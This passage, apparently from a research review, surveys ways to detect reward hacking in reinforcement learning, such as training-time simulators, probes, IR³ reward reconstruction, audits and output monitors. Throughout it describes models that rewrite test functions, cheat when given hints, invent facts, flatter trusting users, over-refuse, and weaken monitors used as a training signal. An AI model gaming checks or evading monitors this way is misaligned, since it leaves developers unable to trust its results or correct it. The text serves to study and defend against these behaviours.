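Which tasks teach an agent to hack is a harder question, and answering it takes records of many runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which small language models practised programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. They used some of these runs to build a simulator of training. For every training prompt, the simulator stores the probability that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes B from these probabilities, then updates the whole table S:

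$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The term α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. The working version applies the same kind of update to transformed probabilities. A hack on one prompt can raise the probability of hacking on others, so the simulator can estimate which prompts contribute most to hacking.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict onset, the point at which half of rollouts contain the hack, for a four-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes. Its error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. The initial hacking rate predicted onset poorly, as some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. When the researchers used the simulator to choose a better order for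 the same training problems, the model trained for 96.6% longer before onset. The method depends on a detector that already recognises the hack in each rollout, so it can't reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of.

### What developers can do with a date

Suppose the share of suspicious rollouts starts to climb at step 140. The developers can pause the run and look at the tasks in the batches around that step, starting with those the model has suddenly begun to pass. Reading its answers should show whether it learned to solve them or found a loophole. If it found a loophole, the developers can close it, check other tasks for the same flaw, return to a checkpoint from before step 140 and resume training. If they discover the hack only in the finished policy, they have to search every task used in training or test saved checkpoints one by one to find when the hack began, and they have already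 paid for the whole run.

The weak point in this plan is tracing a change from a batch to the particular rollouts responsible. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small language model to show a planted behaviour with a known cause, then checked whether automatic methods could trace the behaviour to the rollouts that taught it. As a control, he ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly each step pushed on the weights. This ranking did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance, and on two of three random seeds it matched or beat the best method designed for tracing. Much of what looks like successful tracing may therefore only reflect which steps changed the model most. Developers who know when a change happened should probably read the rollouts themselves and put little trust in an automatic ranking.

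### AlphaZero's chess knowledge

The template for studies of this kind is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), which tracked a DeepMind program as it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. A search procedure then uses both to look ahead. Training lasted a million steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000.

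McGrath and colleagues wanted to know when the network began to represent ideas that human players use. They took many of these concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores a position by adding up hand-written ratings for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe to the network's internal activity z,

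$$g(z) = \mathbf{w}^{\top} z + b,$$

choosing the weights **w** and the constant b so that g came as close as possible to the concept's true value. They fitted a separate probe at each layer of the network and at many checkpoints, and penalised large weights so that each probe used only a small part of the activity. Accuracy on new positions ran from 0, no better than always guessing the average, to 1 for perfect prediction.

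All the positions came from human games and stayed the same for every checkpoint, so a rise in accuracy had to come from a change in the network. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't find a pattern in just any data.

Many concepts started becoming more readable at around 32,000 steps. Probes for Stockfish's overall score did badly early on, began to improve after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers from 64,000. The timing was very similar in a second training run.

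A probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, which predicts the network's own value output v from the concepts c₁ to c_J:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \cdots + w_J c_J + b)$$

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The formula is very close to a refitted surrogate, since it is readable and is fitted again at each checkpoint to imitate one of the network's outputs. However, it imitates the network's evaluation of a position, not its choice of move.

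The weights changed in an order familiar to chess teachers. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. In a simpler version that used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the values in beginners' books after about 128,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reached similar conclusions by looking at games between successive checkpoints before he saw the other results. He judged that the network learned to value material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps and improved mainly in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000.

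The final network also doesn't show how its opening preferences developed. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability, then quickly adopted the standard ones. In positions where both sides had advanced the king's pawn two squares, it adopted two continuations for White, a knight move and a queen's pawn advance, but soon dropped the pawn advance. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, two of four training runs ended with about 90% of the probability on one reply for Black, and the other two ended with nearly as much on a different reply. Both replies are about equally good, so the finished network's preference was partly due to chance in its training run.

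McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and that there is no accuracy threshold above which a network definitely has the concept. A simple probe can also miss information that the network spreads widely or encodes in a complicated way. It is hard to resolve these problems by changing a concept and observing how the network responds, because in chess a change to one concept usually alters several others.

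Low accuracy can also mean that the network's version of a concept differs from the definition. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. White could capture Black's queen in all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's scoring formula can leave out such captures because its search handles them, so these errors reflected a real difference between the two programs.

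*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied the approach to another agent, which solves box-pushing puzzles, fitting probes every million moves over the first 50 million moves of training. The agent became able to improve its internal plans when given extra time to compute in the same period that it became able to score better with that time. The finished agent has both abilities, so studying it alone would not show that they appeared together.

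AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted, so this work provides no evidence about reward hacking. It also relied on a list of concepts from centuries of chess theory, and an engineer looking for an unknown exploit has no such list.

### The Diplomacy runs

Yan and colleagues tried to do without one. Their data were 6,400 rollouts from two training runs of a 235-billion-parameter language model, the improving run and the stalled run compared earlier. They used 900 rollouts from the improving run for most of the analysis.

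Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through the separate model, Gemma 3, and the sparse autoencoder, which gave about 262,000 possible features. They measured how active each feature was on the agent's own text in each rollout and correlated this with the training step. A language model then described the features that had changed most, rated how interesting they were, and discarded the uninteresting ones. It grouped features that seemed to capture the same behaviour into "meta-features". In a parallel approach, language models summarised individual rollouts, then whole batches, and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

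Yan and colleagues tested hypotheses such as "the agent increasingly speaks as Napoleon" by showing a language model two short excerpts, one from the first five steps of training and one from the last five. The model had to pick the later one, once without the hypothesis and once with it. Three developers of the training environment also rated the hypotheses from 0 to 1.

| Source of hypotheses | Helped tell early from late play | Helpful, according to developers | Clear, according to developers |
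|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The developers liked the summaries best, but the summaries did worst in the test. Part of the reason may be that they tended to describe broad strategy, such as growing hostility to Germany, which is hard to recognise in an excerpt of 250 tokens (roughly 200 words). The counts for single features and summaries are somewhat uncertain, because none of the examples that Yan and colleagues print from those two sources is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Every excerpt came from the same run, so the test can't show whether another run would have changed in the same ways.

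In a second study, 32 volunteers did the task, giving 277 answers about pairs of excerpts, with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Without one, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised this to 100%, and one about imperial role-play raised it to 83%. But only 7 of the 12 meta-features and 1 of the 6 hypotheses from summaries helped. With the rest, people did worse than with no hypothesis. Accuracy fell to 20% when people looked for an increase in foreign-language diplomacy, because several of the pairs contained no foreign language. The individual percentages are rough, since each hypothesis received no more than about 15 answers on average. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who plans to read a surrogate at every checkpoint, because a plausible description of a change can leave the reader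 worse informed than no description.

The analysis did find a surprising form of reward hacking. Late in training, as the agent sent more of the duplicate messages that earned it points, it also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends. Yan and colleagues conclude that a rewarded habit had spread to a similar but unrewarded action. The duplicate diary entries would look like a pointless quirk in the finished agent, but the record of the whole run links them to the points for messages.

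Yan and colleagues also tested whether their hypotheses described useful play. They added ten of them to the instructions of a model that had never trained on Diplomacy and had it play France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. They report the gain as significant (t = 2.91, p = 0.006), but with ten games in each condition, their averages and spreads give a t of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reported t would fit 20 games in each condition. The gain is encouraging but needs a larger test, preferably one that tries each hypothesis separately.

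Yan and colleagues used an existing autoencoder and did not refit it during training, which has the advantage that a feature means the same thing at step 3 as at step 23. They argue that such features could have exposed both the failing run and the reward hacking early, but they computed the descriptions only after the runs had finished.

### No direct test so far

The evidence above supports keeping a record of training, but it doesn't show that a refitted surrogate is a good way to read that record. A direct test would be to refit an imitating surrogate while an agent trains and check whether it reveals reward hacking that an analysis of the final policy misses. No published experiment appears to have done this, at least among preprints up to December 2026.

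Most work on surrogates does not try to detect changes in an agent's strategy during training. Zhang and colleagues fit a decision tree to a given policy to explain its behaviour. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) came closer by building a tree from states and actions saved throughout training, but it used the tree to answer questions about why an agent took an action, not to find when its strategy changed. S-REINFORCE refits its formulas during training, but Dutta and colleagues didn't use the sequence of formulas to look for changes in strategy.

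The nearest thing to a test is the study by Veronese and colleagues. They took checkpoints of small agents and used a program that learns logical rules to fit a new set of rules to each one. In a simulated warehouse, for instance, one rule tells an agent to move forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one square to the north. To compare two sets of rules, they looked at which actions each set recommends in the same state, A₁ and A₂, and computed

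$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}.$$

The distance δ is 0 if the recommendations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In two multi-agent tasks, the distances between different agents' rules kept changing after the reward had levelled off, which Veronese and colleagues take as a sign that the policies were still developing.

A reward curve would miss this kind of change, but the rules described the warehouse agents poorly. Only about 8% of the agents' actions matched the rules early in training, and almost 30% did at the end, so some of the apparent change could be noise from the fitting. The clearest shift was in another task, where one agent tries to reach a target that two others defend. Partway through training, the rules for moving up and down stopped matching anything the attacker did, because it had almost stopped moving vertically. That was a real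 change of behaviour, although a simple count of its moves would also have shown it. None of the tasks involved reward hacking.

Two studies of language models do involve reward hacking, but neither follows a policy with a refitted surrogate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor for a coding model before it had learned to hack, using examples invented by another model. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one, plus 14 that a rule-based check had labelled honest. Similarly, Wu and Tang extracted a "shortcut" direction from a model and found that it barely changed during training. Developers may therefore not need to refit a monitor for a hack they can anticipate.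 A frozen monitor can still follow a run from step to step, but it is built to detect only the behaviour its makers had in mind.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and had a second language model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to earn more of a flawed reward. When the resulting instructions made the model hack often, they usually described the hack in plain words, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. Developers could use this method to find loopholes before a run starts, but it doesn't show whether or when a particular agent discovers one.

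A direct test would give one group of analysts the sequence of surrogates and another group only the final policy, with the same amount of time to study them. For a fairer comparison, the runs should include hacks that disappear before the end of training, like the failed attempts to rewrite tests at the start of Wu and Tang's runs, and hacks that the final policy uses only in rare situations. If a hack lasts until the end, the final policy contains it too, and the surrogates would mainly help show when it appeared. Some runs should have no loophole, to measure how often the surrogates lead analysts to report a hack that never happened.

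## The case for examining only the trained policy

The people who use an agent deal only with the policy that training ends with. If an earlier version faked test results and the final one does not, it makes no difference to them. On this view, developers with limited time should spend it examining the final policy.

A finished policy is also easier to study because it stays the same. An engineer can collect as many rollouts as necessary, try several kinds of surrogate and recheck a doubtful result a month later, whereas a surrogate fitted during training has to be ready before the policy changes again. Outsiders such as regulators and academics often have no alternative, since they rarely receive checkpoints or training logs.

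### One careful fit

Qian and colleagues' method, ReShap, takes full advantage of a policy that no longer changes. They ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes and fitted surrogates to every state it visited, whereas an earlier method used only a small set of specially selected states. For the Atari games, a neural network first compressed the screen into 16 numbers. One leaf of their published tree for Ms. Pac-Man covers 76,141 recorded states, and the agent took the same action in 99.7% of them. By comparison, S-REINFORCE fits each of its formulas to a single rollout.

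The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. The original agents learned with deep Q-networks (DQN), PPO or advantage actor-critic (A2C). The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games; those agents repeated a single action throughout.

| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
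| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Moon landing, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Moon landing, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Moon landing, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Trees were best on Ms. Pac-Man, but logistic regression came much closer to the PPO agent on the moon landing. An engineer would have to try both. That is straightforward with one finished policy, but during training the better choice might differ between checkpoints, and switching between kinds of surrogate would make the policy look as if it had changed. A high return also doesn't show that a surrogate behaves like the agent. One that earns 198.4% of the agent's return is flying differently, so it is a doubtful guide to what the agent does.

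The returns in the table come from the full trees, but Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to three levels. They also gave 50 people a Ms. Pac-Man tree and some feature values, and asked them to work out which action the tree would choose in four cases and to rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the printed tree tests feature 13 first, so the participants may have worked from a different tree. Qian and colleagues conclude that their surrogates preserve "human comprehensibility and trust". But the task tests whether people can follow a tree's branches, which someone could do perfectly without noticing that the agent was exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

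### Comparing the policy before and after training

A study of the final policy can still take some of its history into account. Developers usually keep the model that reinforcement learning started from, and comparing it with the final policy can show much of what training changed, without intermediate checkpoints.

IR³, the reward reconstruction method from Beigi and colleagues, is one of the most fully worked-out comparisons. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Write π₀ for the model before training on human feedback and π_E for the model afterwards. The method assumes that training changed the probability of each response y to a prompt x according to a hidden reward R:

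$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If R is 2 points higher for one response than for another, training multiplied the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by e², or about 7.4.

Calculating Z(x) directly would mean adding up every response the model could possibly write. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by having the scoring network pick out the trained model's response from among K others, usually four, from the earlier model. Z(x) and the earlier model's probabilities affect every candidate's chances equally, so they cancel, which leaves a softmax over the scores:

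$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is from } \pi_E) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right response. If the network scores the right response at 2 and the other four at 0, that probability is 7.39/11.39, or 0.65, and the loss is 0.43. If it scores all five equally, the probability is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61.

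To check the result, Beigi and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter language model with five known reward models and tried to recover each one from about 50,000 comparisons. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it is the highest of the five results.) The two rewards also shared 89% to 93% of their top-ranked tenth of responses, where hacked responses are likely to be. The reconstruction should match the reward used in training, including any flaws, so if the original overvalued long answers, the reconstruction should too.

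The next step is to find the flaws. The network's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of its internal activity, so once a sparse autoencoder has split that activity into features f₁ to f_M, the score becomes a sum as well:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \omega_1 f_1(x,y) + \omega_2 f_2(x,y) + \cdots + \omega_M f_M(x,y) + c$$

Beigi and colleagues call this a scorecard, since each term is the number of points that one feature adds or takes away. They then take a set of responses they already know to be hacked and calculate how unusual each feature's contribution is on them:

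$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

H̄ᵢ is the feature's average contribution on the hacked responses, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution on ordinary ones. The method flags a feature that adds points on hacked responses and has Hᵢ above 2. For example, if a feature for padding adds 0.9 points on hacked responses and 0.3 on ordinary ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its index is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3, so the method flags it. A feature for giving relevant advice might add more points on hacked responses, but the method wouldn't flag it, because it adds about as many on ordinary ones.

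In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restating the question and adding needless caveats. In an overcautious model it flagged 19, mostly for refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The flagged features' combined contribution was then used to detect hacked responses. The table shows this detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hacked response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5.

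| Type of hacking | Training reward alone | Simple heuristic | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The advantage is smallest for overlong answers, where a simple rule already does fairly well, so IR³ is probably most useful for hacks that are hard to capture in a rule.

The scorecard also helped with repairs. When Beigi and colleagues continued training with a penalty on the flagged features, the gap between measured and true reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41 in the artificial case. The overcautious model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused about 91% of harmful ones. If developers can repair the final model this way, they have less need to follow the whole run to find out when a hack began and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

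Other methods compare what happens inside the two models. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both, which makes features specific to one of them stand out. Crosscoders tend to struggle when training has changed only one narrow behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gave extra weight to the differences between the models and isolated the features behind planted behaviours in ten test models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that narrow training can be detected by comparing the models' activations. Crosscoders don't need known examples of hacking, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends them for finding "unknown unknowns", though only as a first step before other checks.

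A comparison can also measure the wrong thing. The "shortcut" direction that Wu and Tang extracted barely changed during training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original), whether or not the model could edit the tests. Someone who compared only the directions would have found no sign of hacking, because the change was in how strongly the model's rollouts activated the direction.

### What two endpoints cannot show

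IR³ cannot show when a change happened. Its equation contains only the first and last policies, so two runs that start and end with the same policies have the same reconstructed reward, even if one began hacking at step 100 and the other at step 10,000. The onset of hacking also varies in real runs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter model with a judge that gave bonus points for a planted quirk, such as praising its own answer. In the six runs where hacking developed, it began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They could date it because they tracked the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the quirk throughout training. Running IR³ on a series of checkpoints might also give a date, but that would amount to tracking the run, and Beigi and colleagues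 leave using their method during training to future work.

The need for known hacked examples is a more serious limitation. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, but acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hack looks like. Without such examples, an auditor could still look for anything suspicious among the features that add the most points, but wouldn't have the index to narrow them down. Outside auditors also need responses from the earlier model, which a company that offers only its finished model doesn't provide.

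### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

Unlimited time to study a policy doesn't help if the tests never bring out the behaviour in question. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that measuring a policy's reward mostly shows how it behaves under training conditions. Their method, REACT, searches for starting positions that make a finished policy behave in varied ways. It runs the policy from ten random positions and scores each rollout by how much it differs from the others in the route it takes, the share of the environment it covers and the policy's confidence in its actions. It alters and combines the positions, keeps the ten best, and repeats this 40 times.

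Altmann and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to cross a grid with holes in it, always starting from the same square. From that square it earned the best possible return, which they note "might misleadingly suggest optimal behavior". From the squares that REACT selected, its returns varied widely and were often well below the best possible. In another test, the agent stood still from some starting positions, which random sampling did not always find.

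Altmann and colleagues measure the variety of a set of rollouts by how far their returns spread around the average. They call this fidelity, but it doesn't measure whether a surrogate agrees with a policy. On the grid with holes, the score was 0 for rollouts starting from the training square, about 1.5 from random squares and over 2 with REACT. For a robot arm early in its training, REACT raised the score from about 0.1 to 0.8. Once the arm had mastered its task, REACT did no better than random positions, because the arm succeeded from almost everywhere. The results give some support to both sides, since deliberately unusual tests can reveal a great deal about a finished policy but revealed more about policies that were still learning.

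REACT varies only where the agent starts. A language model's hack may depend on a few words in a prompt, and there are far more possible prompts than squares on a grid. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters, to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint, such as a note that a senior researcher had given E as the answer. Without hints, the trained model got 45.5% of questions right, compared with 57.5% for the original model. An auditor who never tried a hint would have seen a weaker model and no cheating.

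A surrogate fitted to every visited state can also miss such behaviour. Suppose an agent hacks only in a situation that arises in one episode in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 episodes, as in ReShap, would contain no such episode about 82% of the time. Even if the sample included one, a surrogate that mispredicted the agent's actions in it would lose almost no fidelity. The agent probably learned the hack from cases that arose in training, so the training rollouts are a good place to look for examples. But a surrogate refitted during training on only a small sample of those rollouts would have the same problem.

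Audits of finished language models have had mixed success. *AuditBench* (2026) tests how often an AI agent can identify behaviours planted in other models. The best tools used only the models' outputs. Tools that examined internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it on models trained in a different way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions. Audits based on outputs succeeded more often when a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79), so a model that hides its strategy, or doesn't write it down, is much harder to audit.

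One of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks rewarded a model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user's history suggested a trusting attitude to AI. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned to treat the two kinds of user differently and rarely explained why in their reasoning. In one version of Biddulph and Carroll's method, the model that rewrites instructions also saw rollouts from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, which could turn the trained policy's habits into plain language. But the rollouts were there to help the instructions earn more reward, so the instructions may describe a different way of earning it from the one the policy learned.

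### Strategies abandoned before the end

Sometimes a policy drops a strategy and does not return to it before training ends. Those who would study only the final policy argue that users never encounter such a strategy, and that developers who investigate every one will spend much of their time on mistakes that training has already corrected. One objection is that developers and customers often train a model further after release to adapt it to new purposes, which could bring old behaviour back.

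He and colleagues tested this with their cheating model. They measured how often a hint switched the model to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without one. The rate was 70.3% for the cheating model and fell to 5.9% after training on examples of honest answers. When they trained the corrected model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rate rose to 11.1%. Training on 2,000 examples of cheating raised it to 35.5%.

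This is weaker evidence of a lingering strategy than it seems. The original model already had a rate of 26.1% before it was trained to cheat, so the rise to 11.1% may reflect an ordinary tendency to follow hints. The first round of training to cheat had also used 2,000 examples, a fifth of them without hints, and had raised the rate to 70.3%. The corrected model therefore doesn't appear to have relearned cheating faster than the original learned it, though the two rounds may have differed in other ways. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, unrelated training raised the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Another version of the larger model had learned to give harmful answers to all sorts of questions, and after correction, unrelated training barely changed how often it did so.

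The study suggests a practical reason to keep records of abandoned strategies. PEARL, the method He and colleagues developed, takes recorded rollouts of the bad behaviour, cuts them off partway and rewards the model for recovering from that point. Like DAgger, it has the model practise in the situations its mistakes lead to. Developers who had kept only a well-behaved final policy would have no such rollouts to train on. With PEARL, the larger model's cheating rate fell to 2.0%, and rose only to 4.1% after the unrelated training and 21.8% after the cheating examples. In Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary training on honest answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

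How long ago a policy abandoned a strategy may also matter. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French, then on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, but it could still tell meaningful French from shuffled words until some time after that. If French text came back while this ability was intact, the model recovered the language at once, but if it came back later, the model had to relearn French much more slowly.

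In a more controlled experiment with an artificial grammar, models stopped using deleted rules quickly but kept their internal representation of them for orders of magnitude longer. Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of movement in the weights. With a learning rate η, a steady push in one direction moves a weight by about ηt after t steps, while random noise moves it by only about η√t. The steady push suppresses the behaviour, and the noise slowly wears away the representation behind it. The time each takes is therefore

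$$t_{\text{behaviour}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Halving the learning rate doubles the first of these times and quadruples the second, and runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern. All these models learned from example text, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. If reinforcement learning works similarly, a strategy that a policy dropped shortly before the end of training would be much easier to revive than one it dropped long before. The final policy's outputs could look the same in both cases, though a probe of its internal activity might distinguish them.

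Some traces of earlier training show in the final policy's behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) trained small simulated learners first in an environment that rewarded only finishing a task, then on human conduct. After 2,000 generations of the first and 20,000 of the second, learners that kept replaying their old data still broke the rules of conduct about 10% of the time. When the order was reversed, learners without replay lost their good conduct completely. An audit of the final policy could detect a 10% violation rate without any record of training, but the record would help explain the violations.

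Training can also leave traces outside the policy. The optimizer, the program that updates a network's weights, usually keeps running averages of past updates. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) found that these averages can carry an influence from earlier training that has no visible effect on the model at first but emerges when training resumes on unrelated data. This matters only if developers resume training with the saved averages. Until then, the policy's outputs are unaffected, so a surrogate fitted at that checkpoint would miss the influence, just as an audit of the finished policy would.

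## The case for checking outputs directly

A developer who is worried only about reward hacking may not need to understand the policy. Hacking happens in the rollouts, and training already produces thousands of them. On this view, the developer should check the rollouts directly with a simple rule, a hidden test or a language model judge instead of fitting a surrogate.

The main argument for checking outputs directly is that a surrogate model of the policy can introduce its own errors. Even a high-fidelity surrogate can miss a hack that occurs in only a few states. Checks on the rollouts can also be wrong, but they are applied to the hack itself. For large language models, checking outputs may be the only option, because none of the readable surrogates described so far can imitate one.

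Direct checks can be very simple. An engineer could have caught the CoastRunners boat's failure by recording whether it finished the race. In the invented grid, recording whether the agent reached the goal would have exposed the failure at checkpoint B without a decision tree. Checkpoint C would have passed this check, because the agent there reaches the goal after a long detour for bonuses. The designers would have to decide whether they mind the detour.

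For code, searching for edited test files detects only one hack. Hidden tests, which run the code on cases the model can't see or change, are more general, because wrong code fails them however the model earned its reward.

### When a probe adds nothing

A small experiment with a half-billion-parameter language model supports this position. The researcher trained the model on arithmetic with a deliberately flawed grader, which accepted the correct answer but also the total from treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never produced that wrong total, so training could not reinforce it. The researcher then printed the wrong total in the prompt as somebody's previous answer, showed one example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the printed number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 0.64 to 0.

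Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt separated hacked from honest answers every time, without access to the model's internals. A linear probe fitted to the model's internal activity was almost as accurate, with an AUROC of 0.998. The size of the answer alone scored 0.98, because the wrong totals tend to be larger. The probe also gave no early warning, scoring 0.565 just before the model began to write, barely better than guessing.

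The researcher next tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring several lines of working. The model learned to do the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a probe would compare on disguised hacks, where looking inside the model might help most. The researcher also ran each version only once, on a very small model.

### Monitors in three environments

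Direct checks are less reliable on more realistic tasks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B in three environments where it learns to hack without being prompted to. In the coding environment, it can replace the function that tests its code, much as in Wu and Tang's runs. In the medical environment, patients end their questions by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1 point for matching a doctor's reply and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. In the third environment, the model writes short biographies for a reward that gives double weight to detail, and it learned to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a reference article fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

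Wong and colleagues repeated every set-up with ten random seeds. They tested two realistic monitors. One was a probe trained on deception, flattery or invented facts in unrelated data. The other was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter language model prompted with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. For comparison, they also used the environment's own labels, which are always correct, and made weak monitors by flipping some of those labels at random.

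In the coding environment, a flagged answer lost as many points as a correct answer earned. Most runs with the probe or the judge still ended in hacking. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate in tests before training. Using a monitor's verdict as a training signal can weaken the monitor.

Accuracy before training is a poor guide to choosing a monitor. On a benchmark of coding answers, the judges Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate, at 85.7% and 85.2%. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge hacked less and solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3-235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

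The accuracy a monitor needs also depends on how hard the problems are. The coding environment has the same rewards as Wu and Tang's, 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 for passing the tests, and a flag costs 3. Let *a* be the monitor's accuracy and *p* the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. If every hack passes the tests and the monitor's errors are random, the average rewards are

$$R_{\text{hack}} = 0.5 + 3 - 3a, \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3p - 3(1-a).$$

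Wong and colleagues use a monitor accuracy of 90% and a success rate of 35%, at which hacking earns 0.8 points and honest work earns 1.25. The two rewards are equal when the accuracy is 1 − p/2, where p is the success rate. This break-even accuracy rises from 82.5% at a success rate of 35% to 90% at 20%, so a model that succeeds less often needs a more accurate monitor to keep it honest.

Easier problems reduced hacking in practice, even without a monitor. On problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, all the unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On problems it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of the runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems barely changed the result, so the easier problems had not just postponed the hacking. Wu and Tang's larger model also did not hack on easier problems.

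Developers can also respond to a flag by screening, or leaving the flagged rollout out of the update instead of penalising it. Even when screening used the environment's own labels, hacking took over in four of ten coding runs. Those labels covered only answers that replaced the tests and failed the real ones. Failed attempts at the hack and correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and both sustained the habit. The choice between counting attempts and counting successes can move the measured onset of hacking, and it also affects whether screening works.

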